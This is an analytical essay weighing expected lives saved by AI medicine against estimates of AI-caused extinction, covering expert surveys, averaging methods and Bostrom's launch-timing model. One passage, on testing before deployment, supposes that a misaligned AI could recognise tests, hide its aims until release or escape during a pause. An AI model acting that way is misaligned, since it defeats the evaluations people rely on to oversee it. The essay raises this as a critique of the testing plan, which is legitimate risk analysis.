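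Grace and colleagues also asked how good or bad the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence would be. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction. Between 41 and 51 per cent, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extinction or disempowerment, even though "extremely bad" covers more kinds of disaster. Having to divide 100 per cent among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, may have lowered the first figure by reminding respondents of the alternatives.

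None of these questions is about extinction alone, but estimating the lives lost requires the probability of extinction. If AI systems made all important decisions for ever but let people live long and comfortable lives, humanity would be permanently disempowered without anyone having died. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano made a similar distinction in September, when he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". If extinction accounted for half of the respondents' 10 per cent, p would be 5 per cent and the expected deaths would be 415 million instead of 830 million.

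### Forecasters and public statements

In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants a narrower question, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate of the 89 superforecasters was the 0.38 per cent that The Irish Times cites. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the specialists' estimate was near 3 per cent. These estimates imply 32 million and about 250 million expected deaths, respectively. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that were resolved within a year or two. The specialists know more about AI, but people who expect AI to be dangerous may be more likely to specialise in its dangers.

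The institute later brought together 22 people from opposite ends of this dispute to find out why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. After months of discussion, the two groups had hardly converged.

The institute's newer panel shows that individual experts are also unsure. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions about AI, disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. In late spring 2026 the institute asked about the chance of an AI disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports that Bloomberg regards these surveys as the best attempt available, and that it answered "probably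 not" to whether AI will kill everyone, though it considered the odds worryingly high.

Individual researchers have given much higher figures in 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that "the risk from present models is low", which Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports but many other accounts leave out. Some accounts also shortened the period. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changes "the next decade" to "this decade". The Irish Times uses 2030 and appears to attribute the figure to Jacob Coxon, whose warning mentioned the end of the decade but gave no probability. If the risk were the same every year, 10 per cent over ten years would be about 4 per cent by 2030.

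The conditions on an estimate are just as easily left out. Irving gave no deadline for his 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams's 70 per cent covers three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Someone who accepts Williams's figure could still give a much lower overall estimate if they expect governments to act.

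Irving's figure comes from a series of interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI risk. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told the same interviewers that the chance of extinction was at least 10 per cent, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade concedes its sample is not representative. Palisade found people through its own contacts, those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and safety researchers were over-represented.

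| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Specialists in the same tournament | Extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
| Nine forecasters, 2023 (from The Irish Times) | Death of most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
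| Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | About 2036 | Over 10% |
| Nanda, 2026 | Extinction | None reported | At least 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Extinction | None | About 50% |
| Williams, 2026 | Extinction, if nothing slows AI | About 2029 | 70% |

### How to average the estimates

A reader who trusts several of these people has to combine their answers. Suppose four equally credible people put p at 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. The arithmetic mean, their sum divided by four, is 15.3 per cent. The geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is

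(0.1 × 1 × 10 × 50)^(1/4) ≈ 2.7 per cent.

The first average gives about 1.27 billion expected deaths and the second about 221 million. This almost sixfold difference comes entirely from the choice of average.

The arithmetic mean is correct for someone who thinks that one of the four estimates is right but has no idea which. For example, a patient who has one of four equally likely diseases, with death rates of 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent, has a 15.3 per cent chance of dying. The geometric mean, 2.7 per cent, would understate her risk.

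The geometric mean suits estimates of the same quantity whose errors are multiplicative, so that an estimate ten times too high is as common as one ten times too low. It works less well for probabilities, because the mean chances of extinction and survival may not add up to 100 per cent. For these four estimates, they are 2.7 and 81.7 per cent. Forecasters often avoid this problem by taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), which here gives a 3.2 per cent chance of extinction.

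The arithmetic mean is sensitive to high answers. The person who says 50 per cent contributes 12.5 of its 15.3 points, so one alarmed respondent can outweigh the other three. The geometric mean is more sensitive to low answers. If the most optimistic person said 0.001 per cent instead of 0.1, it would fall from 2.7 to 0.8 per cent, while the arithmetic mean would hardly change. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero. At least one in twenty of the researchers in 2023 seem to have answered zero, so an analyst would have to replace those zeros with some small number. Choosing 0.0001 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent would lower the geometric mean of the whole survey by about 30 per cent. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that pooling these researchers' forecasts of when AI will reach various milestones also requires judgement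 calls.

Estimates of extinction risk seem to differ more because people hold rival theories than because their measurements are noisy. For *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. They found that optimists and pessimists rarely disagree about current facts, and mostly disagree about forecasts and about what causes what. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now, but they differ on how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. If LeCun is right about recovery, the probability of extinction is tiny, and if Yampolskiy is right, it is large. An estimate in between fits neither theory, but it can describe the uncertainty of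 someone who cannot choose between them.

This favours the arithmetic mean, though not with equal weights. Someone who gives the 50 per cent estimate a 5 per cent chance of being right, and divides the remaining 95 per cent evenly among the other three, gets a weighted mean of 6 per cent, or about 500 million expected deaths.

Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. These answers vary much less than researchers' do, but Kauk thinks this probably reflects the models' training data, which include published polls of experts. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Adding the models' answers to an average would therefore bring in little new information, because it would mostly count the same human opinions again.

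### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction through AI are too unreliable to inform policy. A forecaster, they wrote, can base a probability on past cases, a well-tested theory or personal judgement. Extinction through AI has no past cases, and no theory of it is comparable to the physics that predicts an asteroid's path. That leaves judgement, but nobody can check how well a forecaster judges extremely rare events, because someone who says 1 per cent when the true probability is 0.01 per cent will almost never get a noticeably worse score.

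The philosopher Carissa Véliz similarly concludes from the spread of the estimates that they reveal little about the world. The Irish Times quotes her as saying that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless". She also thinks that attention to frightening forecasts is itself dangerous, since scared people may hand power to those who promise safety. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, seems to accept her main point. In International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, he says that "nobody knows how to estimate it", but that 10 per cent within a decade still does not seem unreasonable.

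The objection is right that we cannot estimate p precisely enough to tell 8 per cent from 12 on the evidence we have. But Véliz says that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth than the nine forecasters who said 30.5 per cent. If she can rank the estimates, she is not completely clueless, and her ranking narrows the range of expected deaths.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still have to decide, and that their decision implies one. For example, a government might have to decide whether to delay advanced AI by a year. If AI medicine could postpone 30 per cent of all deaths, the delay would lose about 19 million lives. If a year of safety work would halve the risk, p, the delay would save p/2 × 8.3 billion expected lives. These numbers are equal when p is about 0.45 per cent, so a government that wants to save as many lives as possible and decides against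 the delay is acting as if p were below that.

This reply is sound but limited, because a decision reveals a combination of beliefs, not just p. The government might think p is 5 per cent and still refuse because it expects a year of work to achieve almost nothing, or expects other countries to carry on. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is to choose policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, such as protecting hospitals from cyberattacks, which is worth doing even if p is zero. But a long delay saves lives at some values of p and loses them at others, so deciding whether to delay requires at least a rough estimate.

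To calculate how many expected lives mathematicians could save, Gowers needs to estimate only how much their work would lower p, not p itself. Lowering p by 0.1 percentage points saves about eight million expected lives whether p falls from 50 to 49.9 per cent or from 1 to 0.9 per cent. However, the reduction may be even harder to estimate than p.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Most disasters that AI could cause would leave survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the collapse of civilisation and human extinction as separate events, because people live in many places and some depend little on modern infrastructure. A disaster that destroyed the world's institutions would need another mechanism to kill the survivors. A scenario that ends with failed power grids and famine therefore supports a high estimate of deaths, but it does not by itself support a high p.

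AI disasters that leave survivors can also add a lot to the expected death toll. The superforecasters gave such disasters a 1.7 per cent chance, which adds 14 million expected deaths if a disaster kills a tenth of humanity. If it kills half, that chance adds 71 million, more than twice the 32 million expected deaths from extinction.

Estimates for smaller disasters are harder to convert into deaths. In late 2025, researchers at MIT and elsewhere questioned a panel of 272 experts in three rounds. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*. But a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM. A cyberattack that cost banks more than $100 billion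 would qualify even if it killed no one. If every such catastrophe killed exactly a million people, a 21 per cent chance would mean 210,000 expected deaths, the same number as a 0.0025 per cent chance of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the panel's own report, also warns that its figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

The misuse of AI that could kill the most people is probably an engineered pandemic, and there is some experimental evidence on this risk. In summer 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial, published in early 2026, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted tasks that resemble parts of the work of producing a virus, some with language models and the internet and the others with only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence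 of tasks, compared with five in the other group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the results across tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial is reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but it was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Small advantages can also multiply across the steps of a project. If AI made each of five independent steps 1.4 times as likely to succeed, the whole project would be about 5.4 times (1.4⁵) as likely to succeed. There is no sign of this in the near-equal completion rates, but there were too few completions to exclude it.

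The number of deaths such a multiplier adds depends on the risk without AI. If that risk were, to invent a baseline, a 0.1 per cent chance each year that somebody releases a pathogen that kills 100 million people, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year. A factor of 1.4 would add 40,000 deaths a year and a factor of 5.4 would add 440,000, or between 0.4 and 4.4 million over ten years. Both totals are far below the 83 million expected deaths from one percentage point of p, but the higher one is close to the five million lives that AI medicine saves on the most cautious assumptions.

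Newer models may help novices more. The UK AI Security Institute found that language models' written protocols for work with pathogens became much more feasible between 2024 and 2026, according to NDTV Profit. Even with a good protocol, a novice needs materials and practical skill, and the participants in the trial often failed at the practical work.

### Comparing lives saved with lives lost

AI that brings cures for 30 per cent of deaths forward by ten years would postpone about 186 million deaths. If the probability of extinction, p, is 1 per cent, the expected deaths are 83 million and the benefit-to-harm ratio R is about 2.2. If p is 10 per cent, the expected deaths are 830 million and R is about 0.2. Researchers' estimates of p differ by much more than a factor of ten, which is enough to change whether the expected lives saved exceed the expected lives lost.

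R for different benefits and extinction probabilities (own arithmetic; AI delivers the benefit only if it does not kill everyone):

| Deaths postponed | p = 0.38% (superforecasters) | p = 1% | p = 2.7% (geometric mean of the four estimates) | p = 10% | p = 15.3% (arithmetic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million (faster drug development only) | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 186 million (the example) | 5.9 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
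| 1.9 billion (ageing treated, a century of biology in ten years) | 61 | 23 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

No ratio in the table reaches 100. In the most optimistic row, AI saves more lives than it takes even at 15.3 per cent, but only 1.3 times as many. The table also omits catastrophes that leave survivors. Including them, with the superforecasters' figures, lowers the ratio in the example from 5.9 to about 4 if each catastrophe kills a tenth of humanity, and to about 1.8 if each kills half.

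The ratios may still be too high, because they assume that AI becomes capable enough to deliver the cures whenever it doesn't kill everyone. One of Hanania's readers objected that much of the probability of survival comes from futures in which AI never becomes superhuman, and that AI able to cure all diseases would also be far more capable of killing everyone. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI never becomes capable of either, and that the overall probability of extinction is 10 per cent. The cures arrive in only 40 per cent of cases, so the expected benefit is 74 million postponed deaths and R falls from 0.2 to 0.09. Estimates of p that already assume highly capable AI don't need this correction, but the researchers who answered the main survey question weren't told to assume it.

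## Weighing longer lives against the risk of extinction

The totals so far count every life saved or lost equally, whether the person gains five years or five hundred. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (February 2026), Bostrom counts years of life instead and asks when people now alive should want superintelligence to arrive. It may kill everyone if developers launch it too early, but if they wait too long, many people will die of other causes first.

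He takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. In 2003 he argued that if future generations count too, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely.

### When a launch raises life expectancy

Bostrom's limit of 97 per cent comes from a choice between launching at once and never launching. The 40 years that the average person has left are roughly the gap between worldwide life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). The 1,400 years after a success come from the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.05–0.08 per cent a year. Someone who faces a constant risk of 0.07 per cent a year lives for another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. If a launch kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy when

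(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40, so p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

If success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing remains untreated, remaining life expectancy is 60 years instead of 1,400 and the limit falls to 33 per cent. It rises to 67 per cent if those 60 years are also twice as good as years now. In each case p is the probability that everyone dies, not the probability that developers fail to make AI do what people intend, because Bostrom thinks people might survive such a failure.

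He does not call a 97 per cent risk acceptable. At that risk, the average of 42 years combines a 3 per cent chance of 1,400 years with a 97 per cent chance of immediate death. When a reader took him to be endorsing this gamble, he answered that the calculation shows only what raises life expectancy. It does not account for who gets the extra years, or whether people value the thousandth one as much as the first. The paper states that its models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

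### How long to wait

A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom's timing model includes it. Before the launch, people die at a constant rate m₀ of 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of 1/1,400. Safety work removes a fixed fraction g of the remaining risk each year, so a risk of p₀ today shrinks to p(t) = p₀(1 − g)ᵗ after t years. If developers launch at time t, the average person can expect to live for

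E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400 years.

The best time to launch is when another year of waiting would do as much harm as good. Suppose the risk today is 50 per cent and each year of work removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk. The first year of waiting lowers the risk from 50 to 47.5 per cent, a gain of 2.5 percentage points. One person in forty dies during that year, but half of them would have died in an immediate launch, so the loss is about 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. As the risk falls, each year of work removes fewer points, and more of the people who die waiting would have survived a launch. The gain and loss become equal after 8.8 years, when the risk has fallen to 32 per cent.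 Launching then gives a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately.

In general, developers should launch as soon as the risk is no higher than

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where r = −ln(1 − g).

Best wait in years, by today's risk and the fraction of risk that a year's safety work removes (own arithmetic from Bostrom's formula, without discounting):

| Risk if launched today | 1% a year | 5% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
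|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 15.5 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| Highest risk at which to launch | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

In the 50 per cent row, both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If a year's work removes only 1 per cent of the risk, waiting the first year gains half a percentage point and loses 1.25, so people gain nothing by waiting. If it removes 90 per cent, the risk falls to about 1 per cent within two years, and waiting longer gains little. The longest waits are at rates in between, where progress is fast enough to justify waiting but too slow to remove most of the risk soon. At starting risks above 69 per cent, even progress of 1 per cent a year justifies a long wait, because an immediate launch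 would probably kill everyone.

The figure of 1,400 years looks arbitrary, but raising it would hardly change these waits. If success made people immortal, the best wait in the 50 per cent example would be 8.2 years instead of 8.8. But if success added only 20 years, the best wait would be about 30 years, because people would have less to lose by dying before the launch.

The death rate before launch is a more serious weakness. A rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, but the real figure is about 0.75 per cent. The average person has about 40 years left, but most of the deaths come towards the end of that time. The model therefore makes the first years of waiting look more than three times as deadly as they are. With a constant death rate of 0.75 per cent, the best wait in the 50 per cent example would be about 29 years. Because the death rate of the people now alive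 will rise as they age, the right answer is between 9 and 29 years.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

People may also care less about the distant future than about the next few years. Bostrom represents this with a discount rate, typically 3 per cent a year. At that rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The longer life expectancy is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, instead of 35 times as much, and the limit on p in the choice between now and never falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

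Discounting also lengthens the waits. In the 50 per cent example, the best wait rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years. If safety work removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the best wait rises from zero to 29 years.

If life after a successful launch is much better than life now, however, impatience can shorten the best wait, because people also want the better life sooner. If it is twice as good, the best wait in the example is 8.5 years without discounting and 5.7 years with it. Further improvements in quality shorten the wait only up to a point. At a 3 per cent discount rate and 5 per cent annual safety progress, people should never launch at a risk above 52 per cent, however good life would be afterwards, because waiting improves their chances of reaching it.

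Bostrom's last adjustment is for caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that would either double their remaining years or kill them. To reflect this, he uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a lifespan rises more slowly than its length. In his middle case, value is proportional to the number of (discounted, quality-adjusted) years to the power of 0.74. Doubling someone's years then multiplies their value by about 1.67, so a 50 per cent chance of doubling them is worth about 83 per cent as much as keeping the years one has. With this adjustment, the best wait in the example rises from 5.7 years to about nine.

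The limit on p in the choice between now and never is 35 per cent with discounting and caution but no improvement in quality of life. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's medical assumptions can therefore reject a gamble that carries a 40 per cent risk of extinction, even though it raises life expectancy more than twentyfold. The 97 per cent limit depends on valuing a year of life in the thirtieth century as much as next year.

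### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after developers have built a sufficiently capable system and before they deploy it at scale, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help them. He divides this period into a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several years at the moderate pace from before the system was built, and an indefinite period of very slow progress.

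Suppose, to illustrate the formula with invented rates, that the risk is 20 per cent when the system is ready. Researchers reduce it at a rate of 90 per cent a year for the first four months, to 9.3 per cent, and at 50 per cent a year for the next year, to 4.6 per cent. After that, progress slows to 5 per cent a year. During the two faster phases, the risk stays above the level below which, according to the table, launching is better (1.0 per cent in the first phase and 3.4 per cent in the second), so the developers should wait. Once progress slows, that level rises to 32 per cent and they should launch. The best pause is therefore 16 months, which removes more than three-quarters of the risk.

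Bostrom's models give similar results, and in a wide range of cases the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. In many of these cases, it is also best to speed up the work leading up to the pause, because a year of safety research achieves less before the system exists. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving quickly towards the capability, then being ready to slow down before full deployment.

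He also considers tests that could show how dangerous a system is. In this version, the risk at the start is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, which averages 50 per cent. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a risk of 80 per cent fails 80 per cent of the time. If researchers ran such a test immediately, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 per cent and a failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and keep working if it fails, rather than to set a launch date in advance.

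This plan works only if dangerous systems tend to fail their tests. The mathematician Olle Häggström, writing about Amodei in *Full speed ahead!*, points out that a misaligned superintelligence may hide its intelligence or its aims. If a system could recognise a test and behave well until its release, passing would be much weaker evidence that it was safe. The plan also assumes that developers can safely build and study the system before they deploy it. If the system could escape during the pause, building it quickly would bring the danger forward too.

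Medicine could also change the best launch date. Bostrom says that if people became confident that doctors could slow age-related decline by 90 per cent within five years, without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it. The risk of dying over that period would be no greater than over about ten years at today's rates. (Five years at the full rate and 45 at a tenth of it make 9.5.) If less capable AI can deliver a treatment for ageing, the argument for hurrying towards superintelligence becomes much weaker. Critics complain that Bostrom treats this as a side case and never estimates how likely it is, though he does argue that new medicines will probably arrive too slowly to lower death rates much before superintelligence is ready.

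### The break-even for a delay

The timing model needs an annual rate of safety progress, which nobody knows. It is easier to ask how much a particular delay must lower the risk to be worth the deaths it causes. Let d be the share of people who die during the delay, p₀ the risk before it and p₁ the risk after it. If AI would end all deaths, launching now saves a share 1 − p₀ of the people alive, and launching later saves (1 − d)(1 − p₁). These are equal when

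p₀ − p₁ = d(1 − p₁).

About 62 million of 8.3 billion people die each year, so d is about 0.75 per cent for a one-year delay. To offset these deaths, the delay must lower the risk by about 0.75 percentage points, unless the remaining risk is high. If the risk after the delay is 50 per cent, a reduction of 0.37 points is enough, because half of those who died waiting would otherwise have died in the launch.

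If AI would postpone only some deaths, delaying it would lose fewer lives. If it would postpone a tenth of them, a year's delay would lose 6.2 million lives, and reducing the risk of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would be enough to make up for that. AI that caused extinction would still kill eight billion people, however few it could have cured.

Reduction in extinction risk, in percentage points, at which a delay breaks even (own arithmetic, counting lives and ignoring the small correction for the remaining risk):

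| Share of deaths AI would postpone | Lives lost per year of delay | One year | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 62 million | 0.75 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| 30% | 19 million | 0.22 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.75 |

Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown can be put to this test. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could reduce the risk substantially. A two-year slowdown would cause up to 124 million deaths, mostly after it ended, in the years when each cure would otherwise have been available. If the extinction risk is 10 per cent, work done during the slowdown would have to remove about 15 per cent of that risk to make up for these deaths. If AI would postpone only 30 per cent of deaths, removing less than 5 per cent of the risk would be enough. A "substantial" reduction would presumably exceed both thresholds.

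The slowdown does much worse if the superforecasters are right that the risk is 0.38 per cent. If AI would end all deaths, a one-year delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the entire risk. If AI would postpone 30 per cent of deaths, a one-year delay would have to remove about 60 per cent of the risk to save as many lives as it lost, and a two-year delay would lose more than it saved even if it removed all of the risk. So whether Amodei's proposal saves lives depends on both the size of the risk and what researchers would do with the time.

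The AI Futures Project, a non-profit whose 2025 report predicted dire outcomes from AI development, proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, the ten-year delay must lower the risk of extinction by up to 7.5 percentage points to be worthwhile. Someone who puts the risk at 50 per cent could easily believe it would, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent couldn't, unless they also expect AI to postpone well short of all deaths.

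The table shows how many deaths would result from delaying every medical benefit of AI by the full period. A slowdown that covered only the most capable general-purpose systems, and left drug-discovery programs alone, would result in fewer. The difference is hard to estimate because the largest estimates of the benefits assume that AI can do the work of the best human scientists, and a slowdown would target such systems.

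### What people want and what they have agreed to

These calculations assume that people want to live as long as possible and will accept a risk of death to do so. Häggström doubts this. He imagines asking the average person what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that they would dismiss the question as crazy rather than name a figure even as low as 1 per cent.

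Häggström offers no survey evidence, and people's first reaction to a strange question is weak evidence of what they would choose after thinking about it. Patients accept dangerous operations when the alternative is certain death, and Bostrom argues that everyone is in that position. But a patient with heart disease may have months to live, while most people have decades, and Häggström is surely right that many people would consider the two cases different.

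Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This supports his claim that extra years are valuable even to the very old. It gives less support to his assumption that life could become twice as good, because these patients valued a year in poor health at least eleven-twelfths as much as a year in excellent health. Superintelligence might improve much more than health, but most people have never experienced the improvements he has in mind and can't say what they would risk for them.

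People also care about others. Bostrom discusses grandparents who would accept a later launch for their grandchildren, and thinks they are roughly balanced by young people who would accept an earlier one for their grandparents. Häggström replies that this covers only people alive today, and that he also cares about future generations.

Even modest concern for later generations would justify a much longer wait. One reader of the paper proposed a test in which people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes after them. In the example where the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, they would wait about 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 16 per cent instead of 32. They could wait this much longer because their life expectancy falls only slowly when the launch comes somewhat later than the date that is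 best for them.

In timing models that put humanity's survival first, the acceptable risk tends to be much smaller. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that people who selfishly value their own survival should accept greater risks, because an individual will almost certainly die within a century without superintelligence, while humanity probably won't die out.

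Häggström is also angry about how Bostrom presents the argument. The paper states that it takes only a person-affecting view, and Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that would let Bostrom disown the conclusion if anyone acted on it. He thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first. In reply to similar criticism, Bostrom has said that he would not endorse this view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more plausible position and is worth working out by itself. Working out one view by itself is normal in philosophy, and it does not make the arithmetic wrong. Bostrom also repeats the restriction to existing people in his conclusion, shortly before he calls surgery "the appropriate analogy", although a hurried policymaker could still remember the analogy and forget the restriction.

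Häggström also notes that in some of the paper's cases, launching immediately is best even when the risk is as high as 95 per cent. In the basic model, this happens only if a year of safety work removes less than about 0.06 per cent of the risk.

Häggström's most important objection is that Bostrom does not discuss whether developers need humanity's consent, as a surgeon needs a patient's. Häggström thinks they should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before they take such a step. He does not demand unanimous consent, which would amount to a ban.

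One reply is that nobody consents to a delay either. A government that holds back a cure for ten years also decides for other people, some of whom will die as a result. But many people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them, and a launch that goes wrong would kill people who had objected to it. A majority vote would prevent a few executives from making the choice alone, but 51 per cent of the world could still gamble with the lives of the other 49 per cent.

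### Who gains and who dies

The average person in Bostrom's model has 40 years left to live, but no launch date is best for everyone. With the same 50 per cent risk and 5 per cent annual safety progress, a sick or elderly person with ten years left should want an immediate launch, and would still want it if the risk were as high as 66 per cent. A child with 70 years left should want to wait 17 years. With a constant one-in-ten chance of dying each year, the person with ten years left would have only an 18 per cent chance of surviving that wait.

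A serious illness does not always make it rational to hurry, though. If a year's work halves the risk, even the person with ten years left should prefer to wait two years, because launching sooner would be more dangerous than living with the disease for that time. A woman with a high risk of cancer can therefore prefer slower AI out of self-interest, provided she believes that developers would use the time well. Caring about her children's survival would give her another reason to wait.

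Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off favours launching superintelligence earlier, because old, sick and poor people have less to lose, and the old and sick are less able to wait for better odds. He considers the opposing view that a person has had a full life by about 70, so the young have the stronger claim, which would make the best launch date significantly later. He rejects this view because he thinks people find long lives unappealing mainly because of illness, loneliness and decline, which superintelligence might remove.

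The argument about the poor works only if they get the treatments, and the history of HIV drugs suggests that they might wait years. Suppose a successful launch gives a tenth of people 1,400 years and leaves everyone else with the 40 they would have had anyway. Average life expectancy after success is 176 years, so a launch raises the average as long as the risk of extinction is below 77 per cent. But nine people in ten gain nothing, and any risk shortens their expected lives for the benefit of the other tenth.

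Bostrom says in a footnote that p can more generally stand for the share of humanity expected to die, which allows an even starker case. A launch that would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and give the remaining 3 per cent 1,400 years each has an average of 42 years per person, the same as a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone. Critics say almost everyone would find such a bargain monstrous. They add that anyone who cares at all about the future should consider the gamble on extinction even worse, because it will probably leave no survivors to rebuild.

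Bostrom has replied that his simplest model was never meant to capture fairness. He also sees a moral difference between killing a random part of the population and allowing technological progress to continue, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The first reply is reasonable, but it means that anyone using the model's results must first account for fairness. The second is less convincing when the people who launch the technology know that the risk is high.

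Finally, the models include no outcome worse than death. Some critics fear that a few people will use superintelligence to keep everyone else powerless, perhaps for centuries. In that case, medicine that extended life to 1,400 years would also prolong their misery. Bostrom's quality weights are positive, and allowing for negative ones would lower the acceptable risk by an amount nobody can estimate with confidence.

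### Pausing too early, too late or for good

Bostrom's preference for a late pause assumes that developers can stop at the right time. *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, a post that circulated among safety researchers in summer 2026, disputes this. It argues that nobody can stop AI development at a precise moment, and that the danger will grow while governments get organised. A pause now, it argues, would set up the means to pause again and show the public that institutions can control technology. It also argues that because researchers can't tell how dangerous each new model is, a pause that waits until they are sure of the danger would begin very late.

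Readers of the post were divided about whether practice at pausing helps. One pointed out that after Covid-19, political opposition to lockdowns may have left countries less willing to repeat them. Another gave an early pause about an even chance of making a later one more likely, because a pause that achieved little or let China catch up could discredit the idea. Bostrom lists the same danger, and also warns that work could move underground or into the military, and that better chips and algorithms could accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump when it ends.

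Both sides have a point, because they mean different kinds of pause. A company that is a few months ahead can stop on its own for a few months, whenever it chooses. An international agreement takes years to negotiate, so negotiations have to start long before the pause is needed.

The two kinds of pause also differ in how easily they could become permanent. A company's pause ends when a competitor catches up. Bostrom thinks a worldwide ban is the most likely to last forever, because tight enforcement would leave nowhere to continue the work. This could happen without anyone deciding to abandon AI. If the people in charge are never very old or very sick, they will have personal reasons to wait a few more decades, and their successors will then have the same reasons.

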